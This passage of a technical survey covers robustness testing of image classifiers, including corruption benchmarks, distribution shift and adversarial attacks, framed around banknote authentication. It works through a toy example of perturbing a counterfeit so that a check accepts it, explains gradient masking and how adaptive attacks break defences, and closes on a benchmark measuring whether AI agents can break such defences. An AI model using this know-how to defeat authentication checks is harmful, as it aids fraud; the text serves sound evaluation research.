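where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pictures, so a κ of 0.3 means they actually agree on about 66%. The measured values mostly lay between 0.15 and 0.45. At the highest intensity the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still name it, probably from whatever background remains visible. That is a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues described. It may help to identify a half-covered boat, but a machine that has to judge whether a security feature is genuine can't infer the answer from the surroundings.

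LAION-C would lose its value as quickly as ImageNet-C if developers trained on it. When Li and colleagues trained one large model on it, the model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The experiment also shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified.

### Recent vision and multimodal models

Developers still report ImageNet-C scores. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision model trained without labels and reports that it is the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared. Given what Li and colleagues found, such a ranking is weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar damage.

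Multimodal models take a picture and a question and answer in words, so testers measure the effect of image damage by the drop in correct answers. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), noise at the highest severity lowered the score of one such model, LLaVA with a CLIP image encoder, from 61.9 to only 57.4 on questions about photographs. Other kinds of damage lower scores far more. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven on-or-off changes such as mirroring, for 133 settings in all. On MMBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% right with clean images.

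Most mild corruptions lowered scores by a point or less, but the severity labels didn't reliably predict the larger drops. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, whereas mild frosted-glass blur, which looks much less serious, lowered them by 8.1. Each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting, and the largest drops came from resampling and geometric distortion. Flipping the picture top to bottom lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. Banknote software has to accept notes fed in upside down, so orientation needs its own test even though it isn't damage. The tested models have 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

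Saxena and colleagues also replaced AlexNet as the yardstick. They ran each model with the picture removed and divided the loss from corruption by the loss from having no picture at all:

$$\text{Relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with clean pictures. Without pictures it still got 43.0% right, because many answers can be guessed from the wording of the question. Its largest drop from image damage, 29.4 points, therefore removed 62% of the benefit of having the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of university-level questions, the smallest Qwen model gained only 7.1 points from the pictures, and its average score rose slightly when they were damaged. Tests where the image adds so little to the score are a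 poor way to measure the effect of image damage.

### Damage sorted by cause

If mild glass blur does more harm than heavy darkening, "severity 3" doesn't represent the same amount of harm for every kind of damage. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts damage by its cause and its visual effect. It combines four causes (the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, and data transfer) with effects such as noise, blur or colour change to give 12 groups. This separates kinds of damage that look alike. Defocus depends on the lens and the distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the picture. A note sorter could suffer from any of these, and each would require the engineer to fix a different part.

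To compare doses, Becker and colleagues measured how far each severity level actually changes the image. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical change of a tenth of the full range gives 20 decibels, and lower values mean a larger change. At level 1, the program called "Gaussian blur" in the ImageNet-C family gives 27.5 decibels, while a program of the same name from image-quality research leaves the picture unchanged. Even within the ImageNet-C family the levels can run backwards. Elastic stretching gives 14.4 decibels at level 1 and 18.2 at level 5, so by this measure the mildest setting changes the image more than the strongest one does.

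Becker and colleagues offer PSNR only as a description of the damage, and it doesn't measure how hard the images are to classify. At every level, brightness changes alter the pixels far more than JPEG compression does, yet AlexNet's error rate was slightly lower under brightness changes (56.5%, against 60.7%). A useful report would give the physical cause of the damage, its measured strength and the error rate side by side.

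Becker and colleagues tested the scheme on programs that locate objects in photographs, not on classifiers. Simulated hardware faults, such as a broken sensor or a memory error, caused abrupt failures that the usual corruption sets hardly represent. The scheme's four causes do not include the photographed object itself, so it leaves out creases and stains, which matter for images of money.

### Whether simulated damage matches real damage

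A corruption suite for one task should start from what actually happens to the camera and the object. *From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025), a study of disease in mango leaves, makes a common compromise by applying all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four extra ones, without selecting any for leaves. It uses 4,000 leaf photographs in eight classes, with ResNet-101 as the baseline instead of AlexNet.

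| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, a small network designed for mango leaves | 0.5% | 48.9 | 134.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% | 63.4 | 175.2 |
| Xception | 2.1% | 94.5 | 260.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

LCNN and VGG-16 perform almost equally well on clean images but very differently on damaged ones, a difference that testing on clean images alone would not have shown. ResNet-101 ranks first on the relative measure, but only because it already misclassifies a third of clean images and so has less accuracy to lose. Relative scores are misleading when accuracy on clean images is that low.

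The absolute figures are probably too favourable, because De Andrade and colleagues damaged all 4,000 photographs, apparently including those on which the networks had trained. LCNN's error on undamaged photographs was 0.5% in this comparison but about 3% on held-out images, which fits that explanation. The suite also gives little idea of performance in an orchard, since they didn't compare the simulated damage with field photographs. LCNN's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, stayed at 0.99 under pixelation but fell to 0.46 under changed saturation and 0.23 under changed contrast. These changes matter for this task presumably because the network recognises disease by colour and shading. By the same reasoning, a suite for banknotes should mainly test damage to the features on which the machine relies.

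Checking a simulation against reality requires simulated and physical versions of the same image. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that cameras had recaptured from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper prints under 162. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to the originals and, for each of 44 classifiers, averaged the probability given to the correct class across each picture's corrupted versions. They then ranked the pictures that the classifier got right when clean, from lowest average to highest, and asked how many of the physical failures fell in the first fifth of the list.

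| Ranking used to pick 20% of pictures | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Response to simulated corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Response to ordinary image transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |

A random fifth would contain about 20% of the failures, so the simulated damage does help predict real failures. However, the classifier's confidence on the clean picture already provided much of this information, and more than half of the failures on prints were outside the chosen fifth. The figures also cover only the milder conditions, where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy.

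Photographing a fresh print changes the camera and the light but doesn't wear the paper. The equivalent experiment for banknotes would be to scan a batch of new notes, simulate soiling on the scans, put the notes into circulation and scan them again months later. If the notes that failed under simulated soiling were mostly the ones that failed after real use, a laboratory could rely on the simulation to choose which notes to test.

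## Newly collected test sets and natural distribution shift

A corruption program can add only the damage its programmer thought of. Testers can instead collect new images, either by repeating the procedure that produced the original test set or by going to new places, cameras or dates, and run existing classifiers on them without retraining. Researchers call the differences between the new and original images natural distribution shift, because nobody has altered the pictures. These tests take more work, since people have to find and label every image. Many things usually change at once, so testers can't easily tell which change caused an error.

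### Repeating the ImageNet recipe

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set, now called ImageNetV2, built by following ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible. The team returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and took pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers saw 48 pictures at a time for one class, such as goldfish, and clicked on those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who clicked on it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some original test pictures, so the team could choose ten new pictures per class with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

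Classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way. Another suspect was tuning, because developers had adjusted their networks against the same ImageNet pictures for years. In that case the newest networks should have gained less and less on the new set, but the fitted line was

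$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Tuning could still have cost every network the same amount, which this comparison can't detect.

Recht and colleagues therefore suspected the choice of pictures. They drew three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels.

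| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | -11.8 points |
| Take only pictures at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | -3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for selecting test images moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best neural networks since AlexNet. A score on worn banknotes probably depends just as heavily on who decided which notes were too damaged to include.

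*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers' answers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. The paper compares the problem to flipping two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time and look rigged, but it will still land heads only half the time in later flips. Flickr's unfiltered pool probably contains more unclear pictures than ImageNet, so a high score for a Flickr picture is more likely to be luck.

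In the simplest model, n workers judge each picture. A share n/(n + k) of the new set then has the intended distribution of clarity, and the rest has the same distribution as the unfiltered pool. The constant k is larger when the pictures in the pool are more alike. With k = 4, the share that matches the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the first round of judgements had put the new pictures slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. A laboratory that matches two sets of worn notes by eye could make the same mistake, and should grade them again after matching.

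Less clear pictures may not fully explain why classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both.

### Objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to show which differences cause the errors. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Randomly chosen instructions specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A box on the phone's screen showed how to line up the object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. Many of the rejected photographs showed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

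Six networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, measured on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. It mostly returned to ImageNet levels when the test included only the favourable settings. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test, so most of the objects were still recognisable. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only from 29% to 50%.

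A banknote laboratory could copy this design by randomly assigning notes to different machines, feed directions and transport speeds. It could then trace a loss of accuracy to one of these factors.

### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains about 450,000 small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. It trains on patches from three hospitals, developers use the fourth hospital's patches to choose settings, and the fifth's are used for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in each group contain tumour,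 so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Source of the test patches | Average accuracy over ten training runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which means much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. The 93.2% figure is probably too high, because the test patches behind it came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which is a form of leakage.

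The ten runs differed only in their random starting points, yet their scores at the fifth hospital varied widely. Scores at the first four hospitals didn't reliably predict which runs would do well at the fifth. Three training methods designed for such shifts averaged between 59.5% and 68.4%, below ordinary training. Earlier researchers had closed the gap on similar slides by varying the stain colours during training, so a specific remedy can work once the cause is known.

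New camera sites caused a comparable problem in another WILDS dataset, where the F1 score for recognising animal species fell from 0.47 to 0.31. WILDS can't show how often a new site hurts performance, though, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets in which the shift did little harm.

### The accuracy line and its exceptions

The old ImageNet test overstated accuracy but still ranked the networks well. The relation between old and new scores is closest to a straight line when both pass through the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹:

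$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the original ImageNet test set to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-152's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. When accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, the line through those two points has slope u = 0.96 and intercept v = -0.31. For the network that scored 82.9% on the original test set, the line predicts 72.6% on ImageNetV2, and the measured accuracy was 72.2%. For an older method that scored 35.1%, it predicts 25.1%, and the measured accuracy was 24.1%.

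Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier with skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the pictures gives

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying Φ⁻¹ to accuracy gives a value that increases linearly with skill. Because this holds for both test sets, plotting the values for one set against those for the other also gives a straight line. Harder pictures raise μ, which lowers the line.

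Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found similar lines for several other kinds of shift. Training longer or on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Original test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its test set | 0.997 |
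| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera sites, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

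The tissue slides are the clearest exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. This may be partly because patches from the same slide are nearly identical. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures, the scores became more erratic. A test set with thousands of scans of a few dozen banknotes would have the same weakness.

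The line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this in experiments on coloured digits and satellite images, using models trained on data with many wrong labels and a misleading cue. On the satellite images, the usual upward slope returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

An attacker can also break the pattern. Miller and colleagues prove a version of the line for linear classifiers and two classes that follow normal distributions in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Then

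$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}})$$

with an error of order 1/√d. The error is small because, as with Gaussian noise, a random direction in many dimensions hardly affects a given classifier, whereas an attacker who knows the classifier can choose the one that does. Clean accuracy may therefore help a manufacturer guess which model will cope best with a new camera, but it is a poor guide to which will cope best with a new forgery.

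### Whether robustness to artificial damage carries over

Because of the line, a classifier with a high score on shifted images may simply be more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues remove this effect by defining effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts. A network that scores 69% where the line predicts 67% has an effective robustness of two points.

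Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which included the ImageNet-C corruptions, several attacks and seven natural shifts. Robustness to artificial damage rarely carried over to the natural shifts. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and -0.05 with robustness to attacks. Wei and colleagues found that simulated damage helps predict which pictures will fail after recapture. The two findings are compatible because Wei and colleagues compared pictures for a given classifier, whereas Taori and colleagues compared classifiers.

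Some benefits did carry over. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line on neighbouring video frames. However, adversarial training of ResNet-50 models lowered their actual accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Brightness and blur tests predicted natural shifts better than most other corruption tests, a difference that averaging over many corruptions can hide.

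Taori and colleagues also found a problem with collecting only difficult pictures. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while more accurate ones gain at least eight points for every point gained on ImageNet. A test deck made up of notes that one machine had rejected would be similarly biased against machines like that one.

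More training data was the main source of effective robustness across natural shifts, but it didn't always help. In the best case, training on 300 million images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same images gained nothing.

### Web-scale models and familiar pictures

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break the usual pattern, in which a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on other test sets. It learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. An open version did worse than ImageNet-trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better on sketches and artistic renditions, where it scored well above what the pattern predicts.

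One explanation is that a model never trained on ImageNet hasn't learned its quirks. Miller and colleagues found some support for this: networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its repeat than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. However, two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line, so avoiding the original training set can't be the whole explanation.

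The rival explanation is that CLIP had already seen similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, the web collection used to train the open version of CLIP. They found near-duplicates there for 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, while ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates for only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no similar picture in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

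These figures could reflect how common or easy the sketches were, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without close copies of the test pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web image that was even more similar. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close copies can't account for most of CLIP's advantage.

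*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites a later experiment in which CLIP failed to generalise after researchers removed all non-natural images, such as drawings, from its training data. The evidence therefore suggests that CLIP needs training on pictures that aren't photographs, though not on near-copies of the test sketches. A sketch is hardly a distribution shift for a model trained on such pictures. Web training probably helps more with phone photographs of banknotes than with infrared scans from a sorting machine, which are presumably rare online.

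Researchers still rely on the older test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses three WILDS datasets. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that vision-language models may still do much worse on documents, medical images or unusual lighting than on everyday photographs.

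Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone can search training collections for copies. Testers remove the border before use. A safer method is to photograph new objects after the developers have finalized the training data, and to keep the pictures offline. Central banks provide a test of this kind whenever they issue redesigned banknotes, and some machines have rejected the new notes.

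## Testing with optimised adversarial attacks

Testers use new photographs to find the errors a classifier makes by accident, and they also run programs that search for errors as a forger would. The usual program takes an image that the classifier gets right and adjusts its pixels slightly until the answer changes. Researchers have published thousands of papers on such attacks and on defences against them, and many of the defences failed as soon as someone tested them with a well-designed attack.

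### What the attacker knows and may change

White-box attackers have full access to the classifier, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Black-box attackers can only query it or have no access at all. Those with no access can train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the same images also fool the target. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites evidence that this approach works much less well when the substitute differs from the target in its training images, architecture or balance of classes. A counterfeiter might gain access over time. Buying a used banknote counter would allow unlimited queries, and extracting its software would give full access.

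The threat model also limits the size of the change. The most common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means each colour value can change by at most 8 brightness levels. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces this limit to work on CIFAR-10 by Aleksander Madry and co-authors. Tests on ImageNet often use 4/255. The limit matters because the tester has to know the correct label after the attack. A change of 8 brightness levels shouldn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the tester can keep the original label without checking the altered image.

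### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced in 2014, changes the whole image in one step. It calculates the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the classifier's answer worse. It then moves every value by the full limit ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\right)$$

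A toy authenticity check computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − x₄ from four pixels and accepts a note if s is above zero. A counterfeit with pixel values (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) scores 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the check rejects it. A standard loss for a counterfeit is log(1 + eˢ), whose gradient with respect to the pixels is 0.45 times the weights here, or (0.90, −1.35, 0.45, −0.45). The attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, raising x₁ and x₃ by 8/255, or 0.0314, and lowering x₂ and x₄ by the same amount. This raises the score by 0.0314 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.22, to 0.02, and the check accepts the note. Of the 16 ways to move all four pixels up or down by 8/255, this is the only one that gets the counterfeit accepted.

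One step is the best possible attack on a linear score, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image moves, and a direction that looked good at the start may stop helping halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

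The projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) mostly test with 20 steps of 1/255 and an ε of 4/255.

Adversarial training uses the same search on its training images. As a formula, with θ for the network's parameters, it solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

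Many developers save time by using a single step for the inner search, but this can leave the network with no defence against stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 12/255 were 80.2% accurate on clean images but 0.00% accurate under a stronger attack.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

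A classifier can defeat a gradient attack without becoming more robust. Suppose the toy authenticity check rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.02 before computing the score. The counterfeit still scores −0.2. A tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, the one-step attack returns the original image, and the tester records a successful defence. An attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient gets the same altered pixels as before, and the rounding makes this attack slightly more effective. The machine rounds the altered pixels to (0.64, 0.36, 0.54, 0.66), computes a score of 0.08, and accepts the note.

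Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can also happen by accident. If the maker multiplies the score by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the counterfeit's score becomes −200. The gradient is then so small that it rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference. They found that most relied on masked gradients, and they broke those defences. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and co-authors broke 13 more. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts both studies as part of a cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. Ignoring the rounding is a very simple adaptive attack. More complicated defences take more work to break because the attacker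 has to find a smooth substitute for each part that blocks the gradient.

Carlini and co-authors published a guide to such testing in 2019. In the summary given by *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it advises testers to run adaptive attacks, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has converged, so that extra steps no longer find more errors. An attack that isn't working properly also tends to produce results that make no sense:

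- A one-step attack fools more images than a many-step attack. With enough steps, the longer search can reach any point that the single step reaches, so it must be getting stuck.
- An attack that uses only queries does better than one with full access, although an attacker with full access can also send queries.
- Random noise causes errors on images where the optimised search found none.
- Accuracy stays well above chance however large the limit. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier can identify.

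The last sign appears only if the tester tries more than one limit. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, while many papers report only 8/255. Any of these checks can show that an attack is weak, but none of them proves that it is strong.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Developers have little reason to try hard to break their own defences, and few are good at it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that developers would not choose the attacks themselves. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

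| Attack | How it searches | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with the usual loss | Takes many steps and adjusts their size automatically | Full |
| Auto-PGD with a rescaled loss | Aims at particular wrong classes, using a loss that stays the same if all outputs are multiplied by 1,000 | Full |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Full |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help | Queries only |

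The rescaled loss deals with the accidental masking described above. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking can't stop it, but it usually finds fewer errors than gradient-based attacks when the gradients are reliable.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted AutoAttack for a public leaderboard. They argue that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, since each is different by design. A fixed attack makes results comparable, but only for classifiers on which it works. RobustBench therefore accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run their own optimisation while classifying. The toy check with rounding would fail the gradient rule.

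An example in the RobustBench instructions shows how accuracy falls as more attacks are tried. One adversarially trained network classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack reduces that to 29. Auto-PGD with the usual loss reduces it to 27, and the version with the rescaled loss then causes one more error, which brings accuracy down to 52%.

A classifier can score much higher under a PGD attack than under AutoAttack. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.3% under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change which classifier scores higher. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), two ImageNet networks scored 48.4% and 46.0% under a 100-step PGD attack, but 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack.

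AutoAttack can miss errors. MeanSparse, a filter that developers add to a network after training, seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 75.28%. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists a result of 73.10% under an attack adapted to the filter. The network scores 73.71% without the filter, so the apparent improvement disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used only AutoAttack figures and still listed the filtered network as the most robust. A laboratory that tests currency detectors with one fixed attack would face the same problem, because manufacturers would learn to pass that attack.

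### The best robust accuracy so far

The table lists RobustBench's leading classifiers alongside ordinarily trained ones. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. MIMIR is a form of adversarial training in which the network also learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Test and limit | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
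| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adversarial training with synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, with a large Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in 2026. The leaderboard's table is missing a higher ImageNet result from Wang and colleagues, who reached 71.0% under AutoAttack by adversarially training a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images.

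According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, often with very large networks that industrial laboratories trained at great cost. The highest achievable accuracy may be below 100%, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of the attacked images fool people too.

MIMIR has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table, but it uses a much larger and newer network. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of robust networks was on average 8.5 percentage points lower on ImageNet, and 7.9 lower on CIFAR-10, than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture. The loss would probably be smaller for banknote denominations, which are easier to tell apart than 1,000 kinds of object, but even one point would be a serious problem for a machine that has to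 recognise nearly every genuine note.

### Whether more training data helps

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training collections ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with random colour and brightness changes, two kinds of geometric mask and pasted objects, and added the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it followed

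$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

in percentage points. Ten times as much data therefore went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, while ten times as many parameters went with one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually get more data, however, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, and that of ten times more parameters was still 12.5. Going from the smallest collection to the largest would then lower the success rate by only about two points, instead of the 13 that the simpler formula implies.

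Data quality seemed to matter more. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. In a separate experiment, ResNet-50 networks trained on masked pictures coped with new mask shapes but not with new mask colours, much as networks trained on one kind of blur had failed on others. Six people who took a ten-class version of the mask test averaged above 93% accuracy at every mask strength, while the best models averaged about 87% at the highest strength.

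Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes attacks, but none is optimised against the model under test. The results are therefore closer to a corruption benchmark than to robust accuracy, and the researchers recommend repeating the work with gradient attacks. Wang and colleagues' large gain suggests that scale helps against optimised attacks when training includes them, but it doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a larger network.

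### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks are slow because an expert has to study each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues measured whether AI agents could do this work in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). They narrowed 612,495 research papers to 211 distinct defences with public code and tried to run them. They couldn't get most of them to work within a few hours, often because the code depended on outdated software. The benchmark contains the 51 implementations that ran, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

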